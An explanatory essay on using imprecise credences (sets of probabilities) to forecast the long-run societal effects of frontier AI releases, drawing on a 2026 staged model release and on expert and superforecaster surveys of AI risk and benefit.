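# Imprecise credences for forecasting the long-run societal effects of frontier AI releases

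## What does it mean to forecast a release with a set of probabilities?

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasters usually assign one number to each claim, such as 0.6 to the claim that a bill will pass by June. Some statisticians, economists and philosophers think that requiring a single number is too demanding for many questions. They represent the belief with a set of probability functions, which may give the claim many different values, and call this an imprecise credence.

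The idea of forecasting with a set of probabilities is much older than modern AI, but the decisions AI companies now face are a difficult test of it. When a company releases a new model, many of the largest effects come later, through the actions of competitors, regulators and the firms that have to defend their systems. Forecasters have few past cases to draw on and no agreed theory of how these groups will respond. It is debatable whether a set of probabilities describes that uncertainty better than a single estimate does, and what a company should do if a release looks good under some probabilities in the set and bad under others.

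### Releases and their effects

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what any developer can currently build. Its developer releases it by giving outsiders access, either to everyone through an app or a paid interface, or to a list of approved partners. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, which anyone can then copy and alter. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such releases, points out that nobody can contain a model once its weights are published. It recommends releasing models in tiers, with more openness as evidence of safety comes in, rather than choosing between open and closed.

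The direct effects of a release come from what users do with the model, such as writing code, speeding up research or attempting attacks. Indirect effects come from how others respond. For example, a rival might launch its own model sooner, a bank might change how quickly it installs security fixes, or a government might write a new rule. Testers can sample direct effects before launch, at least roughly, but they can't sample indirect effects because those depend on decisions that other people have yet to make.

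A decision from 2026 shows how the two kinds mix. On 7 April the US company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not offer it to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, explains that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, a skill that helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its standing rules on dangerous capabilities, did not require the decision. So the company was judging consequences, and with little precedent. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019.

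Anthropic still let some organisations use the model to look for flaws in their own software. At first these were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale with filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, and kept a sister model, Mythos 5, for vetted partners (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

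These choices may also affect how quickly rivals catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If so, withholding a model gives defenders only a limited head start. A broad release might shorten that head start further, since competitors can use a public model in their own research or train on its outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, treats this help to competitors as plausibly the biggest downside of releasing.

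Defenders responded too, though direct and indirect effects are hard to separate here. The Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, a direct effect of using the model. By then the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and repairing these flaws, and Anthropic hoped that the project would push institutions towards new working norms, which would be an indirect effect. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* finds that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above a 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This count doesn't distinguish flaws that the model found from flaws that people found because they were now looking harder.

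Governments moved faster than either. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* describes how, after the announcement, the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about a model that the public could not use. In June, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that US export controls had led Anthropic to switch off both new models three days after launch. Willison (2026) quotes the company's 30 June notice that the controls had been lifted.

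A company may also use a model in-house before everyone else can see it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a powerful model exposes the public to risk even if a company only possesses it or uses it internally, for example because it could be stolen. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that a widening gap between internal and public models could leave the public and policymakers unable to see the systems that matter most. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company that withholds a model while using it to build the next one leaves society less time to understand and react. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, but grants that delay probably helps against misuse in the near term and that its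 effect over the medium term is unclear.

Withholding, then, has indirect effects of its own, and thoughtful people disagree about their sign.

### One probability function

The standard model of belief represents a claim as the set of possible outcomes in which it is true. A probability function p gives every claim a number from 0 for the impossible to 1 for the certain. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that p(not X) = 1 − p(X). Someone whose belief state is one such function has precise credences, one number for each claim.

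Let G be the claim that institutions adapt faster than harms grow. Suppose an act is worth 10 units if G is true and −5 units if G is false. Its expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. If p(G) = 0.6, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 units.

The believer updates by conditionalisation. After learning evidence E, and nothing else, their new credence in X is p(X given E) = p(X and E) / p(E). Suppose E is the news that software firms repaired most of the serious flaws reported to them last quarter, and a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.8 if G is true and 0.4 if G is false. If the forecaster starts with p(G) = 0.5, then p(G and E) = 0.4 and p(E) = 0.6, so their credence in G rises to about 0.67.

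Having a precise credence demands a lot of the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks what credence anyone should have that the world will be more than four degrees warmer by 2080. If it is 0.75, why not 0.75001? According to the entry's *Historical appendix*, the philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people can refuse to name a number because they have made a "very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one, and not because they have a number in mind that they cannot identify.

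### The representor

On the imprecise model a set of probability functions, P, takes the place of the single p. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen named this set the representor; Levi called it a credal set. Each function in P is a complete and consistent set of opinions about everything in question. For any claim X, the set of values P(X) collects what every function in P gives to X. The smallest of these values is the lower probability of X and the largest is the upper probability. (Strictly, they are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, since a set such as "everything above 0.3" has no smallest member.)

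The lower and upper probabilities depend on each other:

upper(X) = 1 − lower(not X)

Every function in the set obeys p(X) = 1 − p(not X), so the function that gives X its highest probability gives not-X its lowest. If a claim has a range of 0.2 to 0.6, its negation has a range of 0.4 to 0.8. For G, with a range of 0.3 to 0.7, the lower probabilities of the claim and its negation are both 0.3, and they add up to 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is one measure of how little the evidence constrains the probability of G, and it is always zero for someone who assigns G a single probability.

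A set of probabilities also gives a set of expected values. An act worth 10 units if G is true and −5 otherwise has an expected value of −0.5 at p(G) = 0.3 and 5.5 at p(G) = 0.7. If the set includes every value of p(G) between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected value can be anything from −0.5 to 5.5.

To update a representor, the believer conditionalises each function separately and drops any that gave the evidence a probability of zero. If all the functions agree on how likely the earlier news about repaired flaws is with and without G, a function that gave G a probability of 0.3 moves to about 0.46, and one that gave it 0.7 moves to about 0.82. The range shifts upwards and narrows slightly.

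A range of probabilities need not narrow after new evidence. *A new approach to updating beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 2013) works through an old puzzle in which a jailer holds three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*. Two will die, and a random draw has picked the one who lives. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer truthfully names *b*. Before the answer, every probability function in *a*'s representor puts his chance of living at one third. His updated chance depends on α, the probability that the jailer names *b* if *a* is the one who lives, which is the only case where the jailer has a choice. The updated chance is α/(α + 1), which is 0 if the jailer would never name *b* in that case, one third if he chooses at random, and one half if he always names *b*. Prisoner *a* does not know α. If his representor includes every value of α from 0 to 1, his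 credence in his own survival spreads from exactly one third to the whole range from 0 to one half. Critics of imprecise credence have emphasized this spreading, which is discussed further in the argument over whether ranges are rational.

A common picture of the representor is a committee. Each function represents the opinions of one imaginary member, and the believer holds firmly only what all the members agree on. James Joyce used the picture in print and credited it to Adam Elga, a critic of imprecise credence. Unlike a real committee, this one has no chair, takes no votes and gives its members no weights, so six members at 0.7 and one at 0.3 produce the same bounds as one at 0.7 and six at 0.3.

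A forecaster should keep the whole set of probability functions, not just the interval it spans, because the interval leaves out how the probabilities under different options are related. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a major security breach next year at 0.3 to 0.7 if it releases a model broadly and at 0.2 to 0.6 if it releases in stages, and every function in its set puts the chance exactly 0.1 higher under broad release. The functions differ widely on the level of risk, but they all rank broad release as riskier, and the lab needs that ranking to decide. Someone who saw only the intervals, which mostly overlap, would think the lab could not say which option was riskier.

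*Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* (2013) notes that different sets of probabilities can have the same bounds, so someone who replaces a set with its bounds admits more probabilities than before. One forecaster may have two rival theories, which put the probability of G at 0.3 and 0.7, and no theory that puts it in between. Another may regard every value from 0.3 to 0.7 as open. Both would write "0.3 to 0.7", but an option that is best only when G is about as likely as not would be best under some of the second forecaster's probabilities and neither of the first's.

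### An urn that no single function fits

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a choice problem that became the standard example used to argue for imprecise credence. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet on its colour pays 1 or nothing.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Range of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
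| I: red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II: blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III: red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV: blue or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III, choosing the bet with known odds both times. If b is the probability of blue, preferring bet I (red) to bet II (blue) requires b to be less than 1/3. Bet III wins unless the marble is blue, so its expected value is 1 − b. Preferring bet IV, whose expected value is 2/3, therefore requires b to be greater than 1/3. No value of b meets both conditions, so no probability function gives both preferred bets the higher expected value.

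A representor can express what the gambler knows. Every function gives red 1/3, and the functions between them give blue every value from 0 to 2/3. A cautious person who compares the low ends of the ranges compares 1/3 with 0 in the first choice and 2/3 with 1/3 in the second, and so follows the popular pattern. Whether such caution is a good rule for choosing is a separate question. The urn is also another example of intervals leaving out information. The intervals for blue and yellow are both 0 to 2/3, but they don't show that the two probabilities add up to exactly 2/3 in every function, which is why bet IV has a single probability rather than a range.

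The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many experiments have found this pattern, but that some later ones found it less often than people had assumed. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it differently. People who are offered a bet with hidden odds suspect, from experience, that somebody has rigged the odds against them, and someone with precise probabilities and that suspicion could make the same choices. Katie Steele adds a condition that matters for forecasting. The set of probabilities makes sense of the choices only if the gambler's belief is itself indeterminate. If the gambler had a precise probability for blue but could not identify it by introspection, these choices would still be irrational, because no single probability fits them all.

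The urn problem is also easier than most real problems because the gambler knows that there are 90 marbles, three colours and exactly 30 reds. No forecaster of a model release has comparable information.

### Ranges that only look alike

A forecast that reads "30 to 70%" can mean at least three things, and people who discuss AI risk often slide between them.

A range in a forecast may describe a quantity. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.8 that between 30% and 70% of hospitals will have replaced their oldest software by 2030. This is an ordinary precise forecast because it uses a single probability function over the possible shares. The width of the range shows how much the share might vary. The quantity can itself be a chance. Someone who thinks that a bent coin's chance of heads lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, with every value equally likely, still has a credence of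 exactly 0.5 that the next toss will land heads, because the possible chances average to 0.5. The spread therefore makes no difference to a bet on that toss.

Another possibility is that the set collects the forecasts of a panel. Suppose twenty people each give one number for G, the lowest 0.3 and the highest 0.7. The range describes the group, and each person's own credence may be precise. Panels supply most of the existing forecasts about AI and society, and their organisers tend to publish a median or an average. Averaging can make two events look connected even when every forecaster considers them independent. Suppose two forecasters agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average for each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. But the forecasters' own probabilities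 for both events together are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18.

The range may instead belong to a representor, a set of probability functions that describes one believer who finds no good reason to settle on any of them. The believer has no hidden weights over the functions. Weights would average the range to a single probability, as they did for the coin.

We can tell these cases apart by asking at what prices each person would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if G turns out true. The precise forecaster has one fair price and will buy below it and sell above it. Each panel member has their own fair price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives a betting account in which an imprecise believer's lower probability is the most they would pay for the ticket, and their upper probability is the least they would sell it for. Someone whose probabilities for G range from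 0.3 to 0.7 would buy at 0.25, sell at 0.75, and do neither at 0.5.

### Where a set for a release could come from

The committee needs members, and nobody can interview them. Forecasters have several ways to assemble a set, all of which leave something to judgement.

Forecasters can base the probabilities on past cases. Henry Kyburg built a theory of probability on statements such as "between 20% and 40% of cases of this kind have this outcome", and applied the same interval to the new case. GPT-2 is almost the only close precedent for a decision like Anthropic's. Wider classes, such as earlier releases of hacking tools or of any technology with military uses, contain more cases, but these resemble the new one less. Each class can give a different probability, and a forecaster who cannot tell which class is right can include a probability function for each one in the set.

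The probabilities in the set can also come from rival causal models. In one model, competitors catch up within six months, before most organisations have repaired their systems, while in another they take more than a year. A third source is expert opinion. Levi argued that a single person can be torn between views in the way a group is, and on his account the range of opinions on a panel can become one forecaster's representor. To adopt that range, the forecaster must judge that the evidence does not rule out any of the experts' opinions, and the fact that some expert holds an opinion is not enough to establish this.

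A more mechanical method starts from one best guess. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) relaxes a single reference distribution into a set of distributions around it. The forecaster still has to decide how far to relax it.

A forecast can also be a range when every input is precise. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to the claim that banks and utilities get good defensive tools in time and 0.6 to the claim that they have the staff to use them, but has no idea how the two are related. The probability that both are true is at most 0.6, the smaller of the two. It is at least 0.3, because the claims have a 0.3 and a 0.4 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.7. A forecaster who gives a single number in that range is assuming something about how the claims are related, even if the assumption is unstated.

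The sources then need combining. Suppose that causal models give a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for G and experts give 0.4 to 0.7. *Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* takes the overlap, 0.4 to 0.5, if both sources hold, and the full range they cover, 0.3 to 0.7, if only one or the other need hold. Either step requires the sources to concern the same context. This is an obstacle for AI because statistics about older software and opinions about models that can search for flaws by themselves may well concern different contexts. Combining them then requires an extra assumption.

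The forecaster also needs a test for excluding probability functions, or the set grows until every range runs from 0 to 1 and the forecast is useless. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed ranking the functions by reliability and keeping those above a threshold that suits the decision at hand, but they wrote little about how to measure reliability. The forecaster therefore has to use judgement to decide which functions belong in the representor, much as they would to choose a single estimate.

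### A lab with three options

The arguments that follow use one invented case. A lab has trained a model with skills like those of Mythos Preview and has three options. In a broad release, the lab offers the model to the public with whatever safeguards it has. In a staged release, it starts with vetted partners and gradually widens access. If it withholds the model, nobody outside the company gets access, though staff may keep using it. Anthropic's April decision counts as a staged release here, though most headlines called it withholding.

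The lab's forecasters think that the value of each option depends mainly on G, the claim that institutions adapt faster than harms grow. They have consulted the models, precedents and experts available to them, and their representor assigns G every probability from 0.3 to 0.7. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the lab's choice affects how much good or harm results but not the probability of G. As worded, G has no date or measure, so nobody could yet score a forecast of it.

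Suppose that a broad release would do 10 units of good if G is true and 10 units of harm if it is false, and that withholding counts as zero. As the probability of G runs from 0.3 to 0.7 across the representor, the expected value of release runs from −4 to 4, changing from negative to positive at 0.5. A lab with a single estimate of 0.5 would value release and withholding equally, so any small bonus, such as one extra unit of benefit whether or not G is true, would make release the better option. With the representor, the same bonus moves the range to −3 to 5, so release is still better than withholding under some probability functions and worse under others.

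## What do existing forecasts of AI's effects on society show?

The lab's forecasters put G anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a range invented for the example. Real panels have forecast AI's effects on economic growth, crime, health and human survival. Their members broadly agree on some of these questions, but their answers to others differ by a factor of billions.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy institutes, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. Policy researchers are the largest group, with 97 of the 277 experts who answered the second survey (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The institute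 also puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, mostly from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

The spread in a panel's forecasts comes both from each expert's uncertainty and from disagreement between experts. For many numerical questions, LEAP collects a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile from each person, which makes it possible to separate the two sources. The variance of the pooled forecast is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between their central estimates. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast and the variance between the central estimates are both 100, so each source accounts for half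 of the total. In the real panel, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within individuals and 51% to disagreement between them.

Neither the spread within an expert's forecast nor the disagreement among experts measures imprecise credence. An expert with a single probability function can still give a wide forecast, and disagreement is a property of the group. LEAP records one number for each percentile or event, so an expert whose own probabilities form a set cannot report that set.

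### More harm and more benefit

In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from its first survey about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Panellists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by importance, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. These averages obscure larger changes in both directions, since 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level. The scale measures only the size of the impact, so AI that ended most infectious disease and AI that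 brought down governments could both score 9.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered harm directly. The median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters think it is as likely as not to happen by 2035. They most often expected it to start with AI errors in critical infrastructure or with a cyberattack.

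For other questions, panellists had to assume a given pace of AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The tenth survey used the same method for benefits, and the institute reports it in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

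| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. Experts put the chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid.

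The median expert expects faster progress to bring both more harm and more good. The surveys don't settle how to weigh ten extra years of life expectancy against eight extra percentage points of catastrophic risk. The medians also don't show whether the same experts expect both the gains and the losses, which anyone calculating an expected value would need to know.

### A scenario is not a release

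A conditional forecast describes what someone would expect on learning that the world had turned out a certain way, which may differ from what would happen if somebody pushed the world in that direction. The eight-point gap between 2% and 10% therefore may not measure the effect of speeding AI up, and shares of it can't simply be assigned to the companies that release models. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) caution that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in ways that go beyond AI, so the gap between their own scenarios is not a cleanly identified causal effect. For example, progress might be faster where governments regulate lightly, and light regulation might raise the risk by itself.

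Even if the whole gap were causal, a single release would account for an unknown and probably small part of it. Suppose a broad release moved one percentage point of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one and affected the risk in no other way. It would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 × 8, or 0.08 percentage points. Both assumptions are doubtful. A release might slow progress, for example by provoking a government into restricting the next model. It might also change the risk within each scenario, by giving defenders practice or by spreading a dangerous skill. To estimate a release's effect, forecasters would need to compare the same world with and without it, and LEAP's scenarios don't make that comparison.

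### Where the disagreement lies

Two studies examined why forecasters disagree, and both found that much of the disagreement is about how AI's capabilities will change society.

In a smaller pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute first asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms. Progress would count as tripling if effective compute grew at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, bringing the two groups close to agreement.

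The participants then considered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use within one year. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

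Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. On average, the economists gave a 14% probability to rapid AI progress by 2030. Their median forecast for annual US economic growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% overall and 3.5% under rapid progress, while the AI professionals' median under rapid progress was 5.3%. A breakdown of the variance showed that the economists disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and less about how soon it would arrive. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mainly about timing.

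If that is right, better tests of what models can do would leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Tests could show whether a model can find flaws in a bank's software, but people would still disagree about how banks, criminals and regulators would respond. Those responses also produce the indirect effects of a release.

The same study shows how hard it is to report a single probability function. The fitted forecasts of between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question and date, were incoherent. The spread they gave for the future as a whole was too narrow, given the spread they gave for the rapid scenario and the probability they put on it, so no probability function fits all their answers. This is weak evidence of imprecise credence, since people answering many linked questions will make mistakes, and the curves fitted to their answers may have caused some of the incoherence.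 But forecasters of institutional change after a release have much less evidence than forecasters of growth, who have decades of good data.

### Estimates of extinction

Forecasters differ most about human extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while the median AI expert put it at 12%. For extinction caused by AI, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the respective medians were 0.38% and 3%.

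The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion didn't change either side's forecasts much. Agreeing about technology didn't bring the two sides much closer either. When participants in a follow-up survey assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

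Individual forecasts vary far more than these medians do. The blogger titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts' estimates of the chance of near-term extinction range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The post *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that 7 of the tournament's 163 predictions of AI extinction by 2100 were exactly zero. A zero is a much stronger opinion than a tiny number because, under conditionalisation, a claim with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, as long as the evidence itself had a probability above zero.

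Some of the spread probably comes from the way people report small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. The median fell below 1 in 10 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events for comparison. Few people's beliefs about extinction could change by a factor of more than 500,000 with the wording of a question, so at least one of these medians is a poor measure of what they think. Experts may be less sensitive to wording, but most have little practice with probabilities this small.

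A lab that included every forecaster's answer in its representor would get a lower probability of zero and a high upper probability, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Whether disagreement among informed people is itself a reason to hold a range of probabilities is a separate dispute.

### When 23% is not a probability

Calculating an overall risk from LEAP's conditional forecasts requires weighting the scenarios by their probability. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be about 2.8% with a 10% chance of rapid progress and about 3.8% with a 23% chance. The 23% figure comes from LEAP's white paper, which at first reported it as the chance the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030.

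The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of 0.1, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. They should then predict an average share of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. Reporting that answer as a 26% chance of rapid progress would give a figure more than double the forecaster's actual credence.

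The institute chose this design because it ties part of the panel's pay to accuracy, and it can score a forecast of votes but not a bare claim that progress was rapid. It still accepted the criticism and corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The correction can't establish what the respondents meant, since at least one superforecaster has said that he answered the simpler question by mistake, and others may have done the same. Critics also complained that the slow scenario already assumes a good deal of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors, speaking for himself, replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds.

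The conditional forecasts in the table don't depend on any of this, but an overall figure built from them does.

### Forecasts against events

The institute published the tournament's first accuracy results in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture by 2024 than there was.

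The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, or even one that predicts no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

LEAP's experts made a similar error. In late 2025, their median forecast was that the best AI system would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

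The most famous test of these forecasts so far comes from mathematics. LEAP's second survey, in August and September 2025, asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

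This result is moderate evidence in favour of the experts who gave high probabilities. If someone had thought two schools of forecasters equally credible, one giving 81% and the other 30%, the proof should raise the first school's credibility from one half to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.30), or about 0.73. The median forecast of 60% was on the right side of 50%, but one event cannot show whether it was too low. Testing that would require many forecasts of 60%, about six in ten of which should come true if they are well calibrated.

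The timing is more revealing. If the 60% probability were spread over the years to 2040 at a constant annual rate, the chance of success within the first 14 months would be about 7%. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have given such an early date an even lower probability. The survey also collected forecasts for 2027 and 2030, which are a fairer test of whether the panel expected slower progress.

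However, the earliest results will make forecasters look too cautious, even if they were well calibrated. This is because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve as "yes" in 2026, but can only resolve as "no" after 2040 ends. The Olympiad and programming results are a reason to think that forecasters really were too cautious, but several of those questions could also resolve early only as "yes".

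The wording of a question also matters, because the same achievement can settle one forecast and leave a similar one open. A question on the public forecasting site Metaculus (2024) is when an AI system "operating independently" will solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The question's 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly qualify, because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, 2026).

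These results provide little evidence about AI's effects on society. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions did not correlate significantly with their views about long-run risk. Short-run results may be better evidence about the pace of technology, since Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But a forecaster who correctly predicts AI's progress in mathematics can still be wrong about how governments behave.

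### The missing questions

One LEAP question does concern how governments behave. In the ninth survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 nearly resolved the question, but the institute ruled that they did not count because the models had already been released.

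This is the closest any of these forecasts comes to an indirect effect of a release, but it still doesn't depend on what a developer does. A lab choosing between broad release, staged release and withholding would want a probability of government restriction for each option. In the economists' study, Karger and colleagues asked for the marginal effect of six policies, such as retraining support and a job guarantee, on economic growth and labour force participation, compared with a world in which the government adopts none of them. A survey could use the same format to supply the lab's three probabilities, with release options in place of policies.

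None of the forecasts described here covers how many months sooner rivals would catch up with a model if its developer made it public, whether banks and hospitals would repair their software faster, or whether other companies would imitate a lab that withheld a model. The forecasts also leave out how a release would change the way developers build and test later systems. Some of these questions could resolve within a year or two.

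The long-run gaps will be harder to fill. LEAP's forecasts about democracy stop at 2040 and its forecasts of catastrophe and life expectancy at 2100. The tournament's follow-up survey went as far as 2200, but only for human extinction. None of these forecasts covers who will govern people in 2200 if humanity survives, or whether anything a company released in 2026 will still affect their lives.

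## Is it more rational to hold a range or a single number?

A lab forming a credence in a claim about the distant future has little evidence to work from and gets little help from existing forecasts. Most philosophers accept that people often can't say exactly how confident they are. They disagree about whether someone with perfect self-knowledge and unlimited time to calculate should still have a range, rather than a single number, as their credence in a claim like G.

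### Picking a number from thin evidence

If a manager insisted, the lab's forecasters could name a single credence in G, perhaps 0.55. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objects that the manager's insistence gives them no reason to prefer that number to nearby ones. His charge of "false precision" is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks people shouldn't even aim for precise credences when evidence is poor, because someone who has them is "not giving evidence its due". James Joyce agrees that opinions based on incomplete or equivocal data should be incomplete in the same way. Isaac Levi worried more about conflict between good sources, which averaging hides without resolving.

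The choice of number can determine what a forecaster advises. In the lab's case, a broad release has an expected value of −1 at a credence of 0.45 and +1 at 0.55. Two forecasters with the same evidence could therefore give opposite advice, and neither could say what was wrong with the other's number.

One reply, close in spirit to the subjectivism of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that evidence often permits several credences, and a person may adopt any of them as long as their opinions are consistent. This view of belief is coherent, but a lab's decision affects people who didn't choose the number and have no reason to accept it.

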